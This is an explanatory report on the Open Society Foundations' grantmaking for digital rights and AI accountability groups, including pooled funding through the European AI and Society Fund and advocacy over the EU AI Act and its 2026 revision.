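# The Open Society Foundations and their funding of technology and AI governance advocacy

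## What are the Open Society Foundations, and how do they make grants?

The Open Society Foundations (OSF) are a network of grantmaking bodies that the financier George Soros founded and his son Alex Soros now chairs. They fund work on human rights, justice and accountable government around the world. This has long included work on digital rights, which are human rights as they apply to technology, chiefly privacy, free expression, access to information and freedom from discrimination. Some groups in that field now also work on AI accountability, which means making those who build or use AI systems disclose what the systems do and answer for harm. OSF does not report AI as a separate category of spending, so any estimate of what it gives for such work has to start from how it makes and records grants in general.

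Soros was born in Hungary in 1930, lived through the Nazi occupation, and left Budapest for London in 1947 as the Communists took power. He later made a fortune in US financial markets. According to an Open Society Foundations factsheet (2025), his international philanthropy began in 1979 with scholarships for Black South Africans living under apartheid. In 1984 he opened his first foundation abroad, in Hungary, to fund educational exchanges and other projects that encouraged free thinking under Communist rule. Ballotpedia's *Open Society Institute* gives 1993 as the year OSF became a formal entity.

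The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper argued that no ideology is the final authority on what is true, and that a society therefore needs democratic government, free expression and individual rights to flourish. People in an open society can voice and test ideas, while closed societies stagnate, according to the summary of his argument in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *George Soros Hands Control Over His Family’s Philanthropy to Son Alex*.

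Soros has given OSF over $32 billion since 1984, by OSF's count. That includes an $18 billion transfer announced in 2017, according to *The Life of George Soros*. OSF has spent $24.2 billion to date and has an endowment of $23 billion.

OSF spent $1.2 billion in 2024, the latest year in the factsheet. Of this, $242.0 million went to the United States and $631.9 million to work that OSF labels "global", which is separate from its regional categories. Spending was much higher in 2023. Open Society Foundations' *United States* reports $401.3 million for the country that year, or 23 percent of the whole, which implies a total of roughly $1.7 billion. Not all of this money reaches grantees. In 2021, salaries, offices, travel and other running costs took up about 30 percent of a $1.2 billion budget, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Inside OSF's Radical Restructuring*.

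### The bodies that pay the grants

"Open Society Foundations" is a name shared by several organizations, not a single legal entity. Open Society Foundations' *Policies and Notices* states that they "cooperate informally", and each is subject to the law of the country where it is based. The grant records list three American organizations as funders: the Foundation to Promote Open Society, the Open Society Institute and the Open Society Action Fund.

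The Open Society Foundations include more than one grantmaking body because of American tax law. The Open Society Institute is a private foundation under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charities. The Open Society Foundations state on a page about their election work that the Institute does not lobby or take part in political campaigns in the United States. The Action Fund falls under section 501(c)(4), which covers "social welfare" organizations and allows much more lobbying. It makes grants to groups that want to pass or defeat legislation, ballot initiatives and presidential nominations, but it does not back candidates or parties. Soros also gives to Democrats, using his own money. Either kind of body could pay for a group to study how police forces use facial recognition, but the Action Fund would be the natural source of money for a campaign to pass a bill restricting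 it.

The Foundation to Promote Open Society gives the most money of the three. Granted AI, a commercial grant-research service, calls it the network's main grantmaking vehicle and puts its 2024 giving at $481.5 million. *Open Society Action Fund Inc*, a profile from the rival service Grantable, lists $159.6 million across 203 grants for the Action Fund, formerly the Open Society Policy Center. Both figures are compiled second-hand and are best treated as orders of magnitude.

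The funder's name is only weak evidence of what a grant was for. Action Fund money can pay for lobbying, but an Action Fund grant isn't necessarily for that purpose. In 2024, the Action Fund gave $200,000 to Adalah, a legal center for the Arab minority in Israel, for "work on human rights", a description that doesn't mention a bill or a vote. That year Adalah also received $550,000 from the Foundation to Promote Open Society for emergency help to Palestinian organizations.

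### General support, project grants and pooled funds

Recipients may spend a general support grant on any part of their work, while a project grant pays for a named purpose. *Awarded Grants*, the Open Society Foundations' public grants database, lists one of each for Access Now, an international digital rights group, under 2024. The Open Society Institute gave it $6 million over five years "to provide general support", and the Foundation to Promote Open Society gave it $50,000 over 19 months to expand its work on human rights and technology.

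The larger grant is harder to trace to a particular cause, because Access Now could spend the $6 million on AI policy, another campaign, or rent. This freedom appeals to the grantee because it can plan ahead and move money when circumstances change, but outsiders can't tell how the money was spent unless the grantee publishes a breakdown.

OSF also says that it provides no more than 33 percent of the budget for "the vast majority" of the organizations it works with, to preserve their autonomy. If so, most grantees also answer to other donors, and it would be a mistake to credit OSF alone for their work. The factsheet does not list the exceptions.

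In a pooled fund, several foundations combine their money to make grants under shared rules. One example from outside technology is the Shelby Response Fund, which OSF helped create after the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Shelby County v. Holder* weakened the Voting Rights Act. The fund gives voting rights groups money and a place to coordinate their lawsuits. Pooling makes grants harder to trace, because a list of OSF's own grants can show what OSF paid into a fund but not which groups the fund then paid.

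### Reading the grants database

Each entry in the database lists the grantee, year, amount, term and region, along with a one-line purpose and the legal entity that paid. The version stored in January 2026 held 20,575 grants. The newest were from 2024, so it did not yet cover OSF's funding in 2025 or 2026.

Visitors to the database can filter grants by amount, region and year, but not by topic. To find AI grants, a researcher has to know the names of likely grantees or search the purpose lines for relevant words. Counting only the entries that mention AI gives too low a total, because it leaves out AI work funded through general support. The total is far too high if it includes every grant to every group that does some AI work. The true figure lies somewhere between the two, and the database has no information that would narrow the range.

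The year and region fields also need careful reading. Access Now's $6 million grant appears in full under 2024, although it covers five years and averages $1.2 million a year. Its region is "Global", while the $50,000 grant is labeled "Europe and Central Asia" and "United States". Someone who looked only at grants labeled for Europe would therefore miss the larger grant.

OSF states that its entities in the United States disclose all their grants, through the website and in annual filings with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. This statement does not cover grants from its foundations elsewhere, so the list may not be complete.

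### The restructuring, 2021 to 2025

OSF has spent much of the past five years restructuring. In 2021, its 1,680 staff ran dozens of programs across more than 120 countries. Mark Malloch-Brown, then its president, argued in a July memo that 40 separate programs and foundations could no longer deal with problems as interconnected as the pandemic and climate change. He proposed six regional programs and a single global team focused on justice, equity and expression. When Inside Philanthropy reported on the plan, around 180 program staff, roughly a fifth of those eligible, had opted for voluntary buyouts.

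As part of the consolidation, OSF recommended $200 million in "tie-off" grants, which were final payments to groups it would stop funding. Most lasted between a year and 18 months. OSF decided to end or sharply reduce its global work on public health, education, cities and the future of work, among other fields, though regional teams could choose to continue it. OSF structured most tie-off grants as general support, so a general support entry from this period may be a final payment rather than a sign of OSF's confidence in the grantee.

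The same plan called for fewer and larger grants. An internal evaluation had found that OSF's median grant was $86,000, against roughly $200,000 at the Ford Foundation and $700,000 at the Gates Foundation. Insiders disagreed about who would gain power. Pedro Abramovay, who ran the Latin America program, expected his grant budget to double to $41 million and thought authority was moving toward the regions. Two anonymous staff members feared that a handful of directors would end up with that authority. The president of the staff union's local branch called the process "well intentioned, but poorly executed".

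Alex Soros became chair of the board in December 2022. In 2023 the board approved a deeper restructuring, with a new operating model and a plan to cut up to 40 percent of the staff. In the announcement they signed, Soros and Malloch-Brown described a culture of "strategic opportunism" that would combine long-term "patient capital" with short-term tactical grants, but they gave no figures.

The new model replaces standing programs with time-limited goals. Open Society Foundations' *Funding New Paths Toward Open Society* presents this as a way to leave some fields responsibly and enter others. OSF also makes multiyear grants to selected organizations, keeps a rapid reserve fund for emergencies, litigates, and makes impact investments. Groups in any field, including digital rights, can no longer assume that a permanent program with its own staff will be there to renew their grants.

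By 2025 the change was complete, according to Binaifer Nowrojee, who helped run the 2021 overhaul and has since become president. She told Devex (*OSF's new strategy bets on longer-term, more flexible funding*) that staff had fallen from around 2,000 to 500 and offices from about 40 to 13. Her starting figure is higher than the 1,680 reported in 2021, perhaps because the two counts include different people, but by either count the network lost more than two-thirds of its staff. OSF still spent about $1.2 billion in 2024, the same as its 2021 budget.

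The Open Society Foundations (OSF) *Workforce Profile* counts 464 employees on December 31, 2025. Just over half, 236, were in the United States, with 75 in Britain and 32 in Germany. Belgium and the Netherlands had three between them, very few for a funder interested in European Union law, most of which is developed in Brussels. Critics had accused OSF of retreating from Europe, which OSF denied.

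### Action by the US government since 2025

In 2018 OSF moved its Budapest office to Berlin in response to Hungarian legislation aimed at it, according to the encyclopedia article *Open Society Foundations*. Since September 2025 it has also faced pressure from the government of the United States, where it has most of its staff and its main grantmaking office.

Five days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Vice President JD Vance hosted Kirk's show from the White House, where he blamed the left for the killing and promised to investigate liberal nonprofits, including OSF. Kane (2025), in *The Anti-Soros Strategy at the Heart of Trump's War on Progressive Nonprofits*, calls the accusation baseless and traces the campaign against OSF to a report from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks nonprofits. Later that month the Justice Department reportedly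 told several US attorneys' offices to plan investigations of OSF, according to Foreign Policy for America (2025), an advocacy group that condemned the move. On September 25 President Trump called Soros "a likely candidate" for prosecution, though it was unclear on what charge (Michigan Public, *'We're not afraid'*, 2025). The same day he issued a memorandum on political violence that promised to "disband and uproot" groups the administration holds responsible, including foundations.

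OSF replied that it condemns terrorism and does not fund it, that its work is peaceful and lawful, and that the accusations are meant to silence speech the administration dislikes. In November Nowrojee told Mersie that the American programs would not change (*OSF will maintain US programming, go to court if needed*, 2025).

In a December 2025 memo, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, ordered law enforcement to map the financial sponsors of "Antifa-aligned extremists" and to pursue tax crimes where applicable. When OSF announced a $300 million program for the United States in May 2026, a Justice Department spokesperson would not tell Beaty whether the department was investigating OSF (*‘We will not be intimidated into silence’*, 2026).

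The threat then shifted to taxes. On August 27, 2026, the *New York Post* reported that Treasury officials were drafting a "blueprint" for revoking the tax-exempt status of OSF and other left-leaning organizations, and that they wanted much of it done before the November midterm elections. Kuttner (2026), in *Trump Weaponizes the IRS Against Liberal Nonprofits*, called the plan "blatantly illegal". He bases this on a 1998 law, now section 7217 of the tax code, that bars the president, the vice president and their staff from asking the IRS, even indirectly, to audit or investigate a particular taxpayer. He argues that even a failed attempt could intimidate large foundations.

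Senators made the same legal point in a letter to the Treasury and the IRS on September 2, which the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published. They also noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had once been chief investment officer of Soros's own investment firm, and asked what safeguards governed his part in the matter. They treated the *Post* story as an unconfirmed report, accepted that a charity can lose its exemption for unlawful activity, and mentioned an exception in section 7217 for certain requests that follow a change in tax policy. The legal question therefore depends largely on whether political officials picked the targets or the IRS selected them by its ordinary procedures. Earlier in 2026, the chief executive of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, had testified that the agency had "never" acted on the president's statements about his opponents.

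The senators asked for answers by September 15. As of early December 2026, no OSF entity appears to have lost its tax exemption or been criminally charged. Because OSF is made up of several legal entities, the IRS would presumably have to make a separate case against each one whose exemption it wanted to revoke.

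## Which technology and AI groups have they funded directly?

Until 2021, OSF made many of its technology grants through a unit called the Information Program. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, the program aimed to widen public access to knowledge, help civil society groups communicate, and "protect civil liberties and the freedom to communicate in the digital environment". In its early projects, which had little to do with algorithms, the program backed efforts to change intellectual property rules so that blind people could get copyrighted works, and it helped put legal information online for free in southern Africa. An archived page from the Open Society Institute also lists a study of copyright exceptions, a guide to information design for campaigners, and a camp in India on digital advocacy.

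Vera Franz ran the program's work on digital civil liberties and intellectual property reform. Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian forum on internet policy, says she played a part in the successful campaign for an international copyright treaty for visually impaired people. She also co-led an OSF working group on "big data and open society".

By 2016 the program was moving closer to what is now AI policy. *News digest*, the program's bulletin for colleagues and friends, reported that OSF was hiring a manager in London for a new initiative, Quantified Society (Grossman, 2016). The manager would work on the manipulation of public debate on digital platforms and on discrimination based on data profiling, in which companies or governments sort people by patterns in their data. Such profiling is a common source of algorithmic bias, or systematic unfairness to a group of people in an automated system's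 output. The issue also mentioned current and former grantees, including the Brussels-based network European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Electronic Frontier Foundation in the United States, and Privacy International in London.

The program seems to have closed in the autumn of 2021. That January, OSF's communications chief told Inside Philanthropy that some program mergers were complete or in progress, such as that of the information and digital rights program with OSF's journalism project (*Major "Transformation" Underway at OSF*). The 2021 restructuring then merged a dozen thematic programs, by OSF's count, into a single global team. The bulletin stopped in September, according to Grossman's *News digest* (2021).

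OSF continued to fund technology work under other headings. Privacy International's *Vera Franz*, a profile of its trustee, states that she directed OSF's "Global Program on Technology & Society", presumably the successor unit. On its website, OSF groups technology accountability with journalism and the arts, and emphasizes surveillance and rules for the big platforms. The 2023 restructuring then eliminated all standing programs.

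### Grants on the record

Most of the grants whose amounts are known were made after the Information Program closed. The Open Society Foundations' database lists the figures for Access Now. DevelopmentAid's *Europe and Central Asia* (2025) and *Open Society Foundations*, two pages on a commercial site that tracks aid contracts, reproduce two more of the foundations' entries. The recipients published the other figures in Open Future's *Transparency* and EDRi's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

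| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now | $6,000,000 | Five years, from 2024 | General support |
| Access Now | $50,000 | 19 months, from 2024 | Expanding its human rights and technology work |
| Open Future | €210,000 | 2021–2022 | Not stated |
| Open Future | $300,000 | Three years, from 2023 | General support |
| Unnamed group in Britain | $200,000 | Two years, from 2022 | Reform of AI regulation, technical standards and tech accountability |
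| Data Rights | $220,000 | Two years, from 2023 | Accountability and fundamental rights in the digital sphere |
| EDRi | €150,150 | 2024 | Not stated |
| EDRi | €214,813 | 2025 | Partly secure communications, otherwise not stated |

Access Now's general support dwarfs the rest. Averaged over its five years, it is roughly five times what EDRi received from OSF in 2025.

Only the British grant has AI regulation as its stated purpose. DevelopmentAid gives the country but not the recipient's name. It describes the work as research and legal analysis of technology law and policy, and mentions technical standards. Standards spell out how a company can meet a legal requirement, so the people who write them have considerable influence over how strict a law is in practice. Few advocacy groups have the expertise to help write them.

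Open Future, a Dutch foundation that works on open knowledge and shared digital infrastructure, has received OSF grants, but other funders paid for the AI projects it lists by name. Its first OSF grant came from the Information Program and was worth €210,000 for one year. The second averages $100,000 a year, less than half as much, but it is general support and lasts longer. For the AI projects, AI Collaborative gave €480,000 in 2025 for work on how investment decisions shape AI in the European Union, the Mozilla Foundation gave $50,000 for work on disclosure of AI training data, and the Bertelsmann Foundation gave €35,000 for a white paper on public AI infrastructure. OSF's money may well have covered running costs while staff did this work.

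EDRi's accounts list OSF and the Open Society Justice Initiative, OSF's litigation arm, as separate donors. Together the two supplied 7 percent of EDRi's income in 2024 and 8.7 percent in 2025, far below the 33 percent that OSF says is its usual limit. The increase came entirely from the Justice Initiative, whose contribution rose from €33,432 to €105,876. OSF's other funding fell slightly, from €116,718 to €108,937.

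OSF helped fund the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), but the size of its contribution is unclear. Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in December 2021, a year after her ouster from Google, where she had co-led the ethical AI team. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists four funders: OSF, the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Kapor Center. Code for Science and Society, the nonprofit that hosted DAIR, lists the same four. Silicon Republic put their combined contribution at $3.7 million but did not say how much each gave. In the launch announcement, Malloch-Brown, then OSF's president, argued that developers should build accountability and fairness into AI projects from the start, not add them as "an after-thought".

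It is less clear whether OSF has funded AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* names three German foundations and a federal ministry as the only donors that each supplied more than a tenth of its 2025 budget. A smaller OSF grant would not appear on that list.

### What the grantees did on AI

EDRi has focused mainly on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which bans a few uses and sets requirements for those it classes as high-risk. In the first half of 2025, the European Commission published 140 pages of guidelines on the bans. A group of 20 active EDRi members and some allies had worked on the subject for years. In EDRi's assessment of its own campaign, the Commission adopted its recommendations "to a large extent" and resolved some of its main criticisms of the law, including the blanket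 exception for national security. The win is limited because guidelines can interpret a law but not change it. EDRi still wants a full ban on biometric mass surveillance and stronger protection for migrants.

The first big test went less well. When Hungary moved to allow facial recognition at Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs, EDRi and several partners drafted a legal analysis arguing that this broke the AI Act, and took it to the Commission and members of the European Parliament. The Commission stayed silent. The Budapest march went ahead, which EDRi counts as an achievement, though it is hard to know how much the legal analysis contributed. In November 2025 the Commission moved further from EDRi's position with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a delay to the rules on high-risk AI. An EDRi policy adviser called it "a full-on betrayal of Europe's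 promise".

EDRi's members have had clearer victories in individual cases. In 2020 Homo Digitalis, a Greek group, complained about a €4 million police system that would have let officers identify people by face and fingerprint during street stops. The Greek data protection authority ruled the project unlawful in December 2025, before the police had fully deployed it. Homo Digitalis received money from OSF's Justice Initiative through EDRi in 2025, but that grant was for work on secure communications and did not pay for the police case.

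Access Now also took part in advocacy over the AI Act. Its website carried a joint statement arguing that the law fails migrants, which was the position of the Protect Not Surveil coalition. The coalition did not get the protections it wanted, and in EDRi's view the final text set "a dangerous precedent" for surveillance of migrants and marginalized groups. Access Now and Open Future are both members of EDRi, so OSF funds the network and some of its members, and joint letters they sign come from separate organizations that share a donor.

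DAIR does more research than lobbying. One of its fellows, Raesetje Sefala, used satellite images taken over time to build a dataset on racial segregation in South African neighborhoods. Code for Science and Society singled out this work at the launch. In 2025, DAIR and SUPERRR, a German member of EDRi, brought data workers from several countries to Berlin to present their demands to politicians. Data workers do jobs such as labeling the examples AI systems learn from. According to EDRi, members of parliament and other policymakers met the workers and committed to advancing their demands.

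### The Justice Initiative

The Justice Initiative has its own lawyers, who bring cases. In December 2024 its executive director and OSF's president announced that OSF had committed to support it for another decade. *An Update on the Work of the Open Society Justice Initiative* (Goldston and Nowrojee, 2024) sets out three areas for its litigation: international justice for grave crimes, "abuses of power by large economic actors that threaten open society values", and inclusive democratic practice. The Initiative would also bring together lawyers from different countries and, for the first time, make grants for other people's litigation.

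The second area could cover a technology company as easily as a mining company or a bank, and Goldston and Nowrojee named no technology case. On their website, the Open Society Foundations feature a Kenyan lawsuit whose plaintiffs want to force Meta to deal with violent content and hate speech on Facebook in African countries. But they present it as a story about hate speech, and do not describe it as a Justice Initiative case or one they paid for.

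The Initiative's documented work on technology is its funding of EDRi. The 2025 grant paid for advocacy on secure communications by four EDRi members, in Germany, Austria, Greece and the Czech Republic. One of their subjects was SS7, an old set of protocols that phone networks use to route calls and text messages. The work concerned privacy rather than AI and, as EDRi describes it, did not include litigation.

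### Digital rights groups after the restructuring

Grantees' problems began before the Information Program closed. In a December 2020 memo, OSF's outgoing president, Patrick Gaspard, froze new initiatives and limited most programs to 25 percent of their pre-pandemic grant budgets. OSF later explained that the limit applied only to the first quarter of 2021, but the memo had not made that clear, and Inside Philanthropy found staff confused. OSF promised to honor existing grants, but groups with long ties to it "suddenly found themselves being cut off", according to Devex's *Open Society Foundations readies for next phase of reorganization*.

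European groups had a worse scare in the summer of 2023. On July 20 the director of OSF's Berlin office wrote to his staff that the new strategy meant "withdrawal and termination of large parts of our current work within the European Union". OSF proposed to cut 80 percent of its staff in Berlin and at least 60 percent in Brussels. The Associated Press obtained the email and reported on it in *George Soros’s Open Society Foundations Intend to Cut Programs in Europe* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). Grantees said OSF had told them nothing directly.

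The timing was bad for groups working on AI because the European Union was still negotiating the AI Act. Staff named the Act and the new law on social media platforms as unfinished work in which OSF had a part. That June, the European AI and Society Fund, a pooled fund for public interest groups working on AI in Europe, had reported that OSF and two other foundations provided core support to a significant number of the nonprofits in the field. The fund warned that this left them "vulnerable to any change of priorities", and several grantees had already raised concerns about the foundations' strategy reviews. Staff and grantees told the AP that, besides money, groups would lose OSF's legal research, communications advice and advocacy in Brussels, and that its grants were faster and more flexible than most.

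OSF did not dispute the staffing figures. Alex Soros replied that he and OSF "remain steadfastly committed to the European project", and a spokesperson promised to keep funding civil society groups across Europe, including those working on the EU's external affairs. Neither of them committed OSF to supporting digital rights.

According to the Berlin email, OSF withdrew because the European Union had provided public funding for human rights and pluralism, which let OSF use its own money elsewhere. The accounts of its technology grantees only partly support this argument, since public money was available for building things but much less so for a watchdog. Open Future won two EU grants, of €450,000 and €228,124, for a project on digital commons and a registry of openly licensed works. EDRi, which spends much of its time criticizing EU legislation, lists only €14,000 from an EU body in 2025,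 contributed by the European Data Protection Supervisor, and describes EU funding as "increasingly restrictive".

OSF reduced its European work but did not end it. By December 2024 it had "significantly" diminished its EU programs and issued final grants to many partners, according to ABC News' *Soros' Open Society Foundations say they remain focused on human rights*. Nowrojee defended withdrawing from some fields by saying that the movements in them had grown stronger. Yet EDRi kept its funding through 2025, and OSF made new grants to Open Future and Data Rights in 2023. These groups' grants are the easiest to find, so they are weak evidence of how many other groups lost support.

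Then the US government, a much larger donor, cut foreign aid in early 2025 under the Trump administration. *100 Days of Trump* (Jahangir, 2025) estimates that digital rights groups lost hundreds of millions of dollars. In one survey, 71 percent of digital rights organizations in the "Global Majority" (broadly Africa, Asia and Latin America) had already scaled back their programs. Among affected groups in Africa, 92 percent had reduced their activities and nearly 35 percent had laid off staff. The cuts also affected large American organizations. Freedom House lost a State Department grant that covered half the annual budget of *Freedom on the Net*, its global survey of internet freedom.

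Brian Kagoro, an OSF managing director, said that OSF did not plan to try to fill the gap left by aid cuts and wanted to build alternatives with deeper roots in local and regional economies, especially in Africa, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *George Soros's Philanthropy Grapples With Limits to Its Power*. OSF probably could not have filled the gap anyway, since the cuts reached far beyond digital rights and it spends about $1.2 billion a year in total.

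Some of the replacement money may come from companies. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, of the Tech Global Institute, warned Jahangir that groups that accept funding from technology firms will find it harder to resist them. EDRi's corporate income rose from €105,482 in 2024 to €416,869 in 2025, while its foundation income barely changed. Vodafone Germany alone gave EDRi €250,000, equal to nearly 12 percent of its 2024 income. The policy in EDRi's *Funding* caps a single corporate donation at 7.5 percent of the previous year's income, so EDRi presumably made an exception or counted the money differently.

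EDRi also became a small emergency funder, increasing its grants to members and close partners from €85,300 in 2024 to over €200,000 in 2025. It used unrestricted grants it had received to help six groups strengthen their organizations, in some cases simply by covering running costs.

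## How do they fund AI work together with other foundations?

In Europe, OSF helped set up the European AI and Society Fund, which pools money from different foundations. In the United States, it joined nine other foundations in 2023 in a coalition whose members keep their money separate but agree on what to spend it on.

### The European AI and Society Fund

OSF and six other foundations launched the fund, originally called the European AI Fund, in September 2020. The others were the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, the King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate, Mozilla, the Oak Foundation and Stiftung Mercator, according to Philea's *European AI Fund is launched by consortium of foundations working in Europe* (2020). They began with a €1 million call for proposals, open to groups already working on AI and to groups in other fields that AI was beginning to affect.

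The founders then raised the budget, citing the urgency of the work, and gave €1.55 million to 16 groups. The King Baudouin Foundation's *Strengthening the voice of civil society in debate on AI* lists digital rights groups such as EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch among them, alongside organizations for patients, sex workers and undocumented migrants.

*State of Play* (2026), an update from the Network of European Foundations, the Brussels body that hosts the European AI and Society Fund, reports that the fund had distributed €13.6 million across 27 countries by early 2026. The fund's *About Us* page gives €14.5 million across 26 countries, so the two counts must differ in date or method.

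### How the money reaches a grantee

A foundation joins the fund by signing a partnership agreement with a schedule of payments. Its money goes into the common budget, and it gets a seat on the Steering Committee, which helps set the fund's strategy and approves grants. A small staff runs the calls for proposals and deals with grantees.

The European AI and Society Fund's *Annual Report* for 2022 describes one full funding round. The fund received 143 applications from 33 countries. Representatives of the partner foundations assessed them with advice from five outside experts and invited 32 applicants to submit a longer proposal. In October the Steering Committee approved a total of €1.9 million over two years for 14 organizations. Grantees request their money in instalments and report on their work.

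In 2023, about 79 percent of the fund's spending went to grants and 14 percent to staff and coordination. NEF took €40,000 toward its own costs.

OSF therefore can't decide alone who gets pooled money, but its staff have had a prominent role in the decisions. Becky Hogge of OSF was co-chair of the Steering Committee until May 2022. Guillermo Beltrà, who led OSF's technology team for Europe and Central Asia, was co-chair in 2023. By mid-2024 he represented Luminate as co-chair, according to the fund's *Midterm strategy update* (2024). Luminate and Mercator still held the two posts in March 2026.

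### How much OSF contributes

NEF listed OSF among the fund's 18 partners in March 2026 and put the year's budget at €3.5 million. Contributions vary widely, so the average of about €194,000 per partner is not a reliable estimate of OSF's contribution.

According to the fund's accounts, OSF actually contributed €594,884 in 2022, which was 23 percent of that year's income from partners and more than twice what any other foundation gave. OSF was again the largest contributor in 2023, with €415,372 out of €1.85 million, or 22 percent, according to the fund's *Annual report 2023* (2024). A single year's ranking doesn't mean much, because the 2023 list covers only the nine foundations with payments due that year, and some payments were for longer periods. Over the two years, OSF gave just over €1 million. Its 2022 payment was larger than any of its known direct grants to technology groups except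 the $6 million for Access Now.

NEF does not break down the 2026 budget by partner. If OSF still paid what it did in 2023, it would cover about 12 percent of the budget, roughly half its earlier share.

The pooled money also reaches groups whose direct links to OSF are unclear. For example, the fund awarded AlgorithmWatch €293,338 for April 2021 to June 2024. It awarded €284,000 for the same period to EDRi, which OSF also funds directly.

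### What grantees sought and won in the AI Act

The first grants started in April 2021, the month the European Commission proposed the AI Act. That November, 123 organizations signed a joint statement calling for a law centered on fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch, which helped write the statement, based its later lobbying on it. Grantees wanted organizations to assess how an AI system would affect people's rights before using it. They also wanted more transparency, a way for people to challenge harmful systems, and bans on emotion recognition and facial recognition.

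The campaign on emotion recognition shows why the fund supports groups with no background in technology. Companies opposed restrictions by arguing that such software could help autistic people. Access Now and EDRi asked two other grantees, the European Council of Autistic People and the European Disability Forum, and both doubted that the technology was needed or would work. The groups then adopted a common position on the Act.

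The European Parliament took up many of the grantees' demands, but governments and industry pushed back in the final negotiations. According to the fund, the deal kept the rights assessments and some means of redress, and at least partly banned social scoring, remote biometric recognition and predictive policing. EDRi's judgment was more mixed, particularly on the treatment of migrants.

It is hard to say how much credit the fund deserves for this. EDRi told the fund that without the civil society coalition there would not have been "any of the achievements in the legislation". But EDRi helped coordinate that coalition and was speaking to one of its donors. The fund also reported that Access Now got all its amendments tabled in the Parliament, which means only that members proposed them. Many lawmakers, governments and other groups shaped the final text, and most grantees had other sources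 of money.

There is better evidence that the fund increased the amount of advocacy. Its grants helped pay for the EDRi staff who led the work on the Act, and the European Disability Forum now has a full-time AI policy officer because of them. An extra grant helped the Centre for Democracy and Technology gain access to the Council, where member states negotiate. This led to a roundtable, hosted by Spain's presidency of the EU, where civil society groups put their case directly to governments. In a survey in early 2023, many grantees said that without further funding they would have to sharply cut back or stop their AI work. The fund probably made the campaign larger and better informed, but there is no good way to measure what effect this had on the law. Its opponents also had far more money. The fund put industry spending on lobbying in Brussels at €113 million a year, about 60 times what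 it paid out in grants in 2023.

Individual court cases are easier to assess. Fundación Ciudadana Civio, a Spanish grantee, took a case on algorithmic transparency to the country's Supreme Court and won. Its director said the fund's money had helped it pursue the case that far.

### The campaign against loosening the Act

Since late 2025, grantees have had to defend the protections they won. That November, 133 organizations wrote to the Commission about the coming Digital Omnibus. In EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), they called the Omnibus a covert attempt to dismantle Europe's strongest protections against digital threats. The fund took their side in a briefing for other funders, *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), which argued that rewriting these new laws would create legal uncertainty for business and weaken Europe's influence on rules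 elsewhere.

The campaign did not stop the changes to the AI Act. Negotiators agreed on a text on May 7, 2026. Amnesty International, EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and five other groups urged the Parliament and member states to reject it, but both approved it in June. The Council gave its final approval at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

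The new law delays some requirements and simplifies the duties of smaller organizations. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a research project's commentary, explains that the law also adds restrictions on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

People disagree about how much the grantees lost. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who unlike the grantees thinks the law regulates too much, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that Brussels had mainly gained time. If she is right, most of what the grantees won will still apply, only later. Among other objections, Amnesty International's *Open Letter* opposes the delay itself because it leaves people without timely protection from high-risk systems such as biometric identification or AI in schools.

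Much of the fund's current money goes toward making the Act work in practice. It set aside €1.8 million to extend support for 14 organizations until the end of 2027. The fund's *Grantee Database* lists €200,000 for the enforcement unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which will work with AI regulators, and €120,000 for EDRi, which plans to monitor enforcement and use complaints and lawsuits. ANEC, a consumer group, received €118,800 to take part in writing technical standards.

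The Omnibus's data provisions are still under negotiation. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a position that would open up personal data for AI training and weaken privacy protections, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

### Dependence on a few donors

The fund's June 2023 warning about dependence on a few foundations came from its own study, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe* (2023). The foundations it named were OSF, Bosch and Luminate. Grantees listed 41 philanthropic funders in all. They most wanted general support lasting several years, and some said that without it they had to offer staff short, insecure contracts.

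The study relied on a voluntary, confidential survey of the fund's own grantees, who reported their finances in different formats that were hard to compare. It did not cover the larger number of groups that wanted to work on AI but had no grant from the fund. The fund's 2023 annual report also described the field as "strongly dependent on a small number of funders", but it was summarizing this study, so it isn't separate evidence.

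Pooling money only partly protects grantees from the loss of a funder. OSF, Bosch and Luminate all pay into the fund, and two-thirds of its grantees also received money directly from at least one partner. If OSF withdrew from the field, a group like EDRi could lose a direct grant while the fund that also supports it shrank. One partner, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, left the fund in 2023 after a change of strategy.

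The same overlap exists with Civitates, a pooled fund for democracy in Europe that NEF also hosts. Its technology and democracy program supports regulation of large technology companies. OSF is one of Civitates' 34 partners. Civitates has a 2026 budget of about €6 million, but NEF does not say how much of that comes from OSF. In 2023, five grantees of the European AI and Society Fund also had support from Civitates.

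The European AI and Society Fund has tried to reduce the risk by recruiting more donors. It has raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months, including €1 million from the Dutch Postcode Loterij, a lottery that funds charities. Its *Strategy 2026-2030* acknowledges "volatility and retrenchments in philanthropy" and sets a goal of recruiting a still wider range of funders. Not all of the partners are independent of one another, since Luminate and AI Collaborative both draw on the fortune of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

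Proposals to the fund have also increased, reaching a record 325 in 2025, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*.

### The American coalition of 2023

The American coalition began on November 1, 2023, as part of a set of AI policies that Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London during the AI Safety Summit. OSF's partners were the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Heising-Simons, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network and the Wallace Global Fund.

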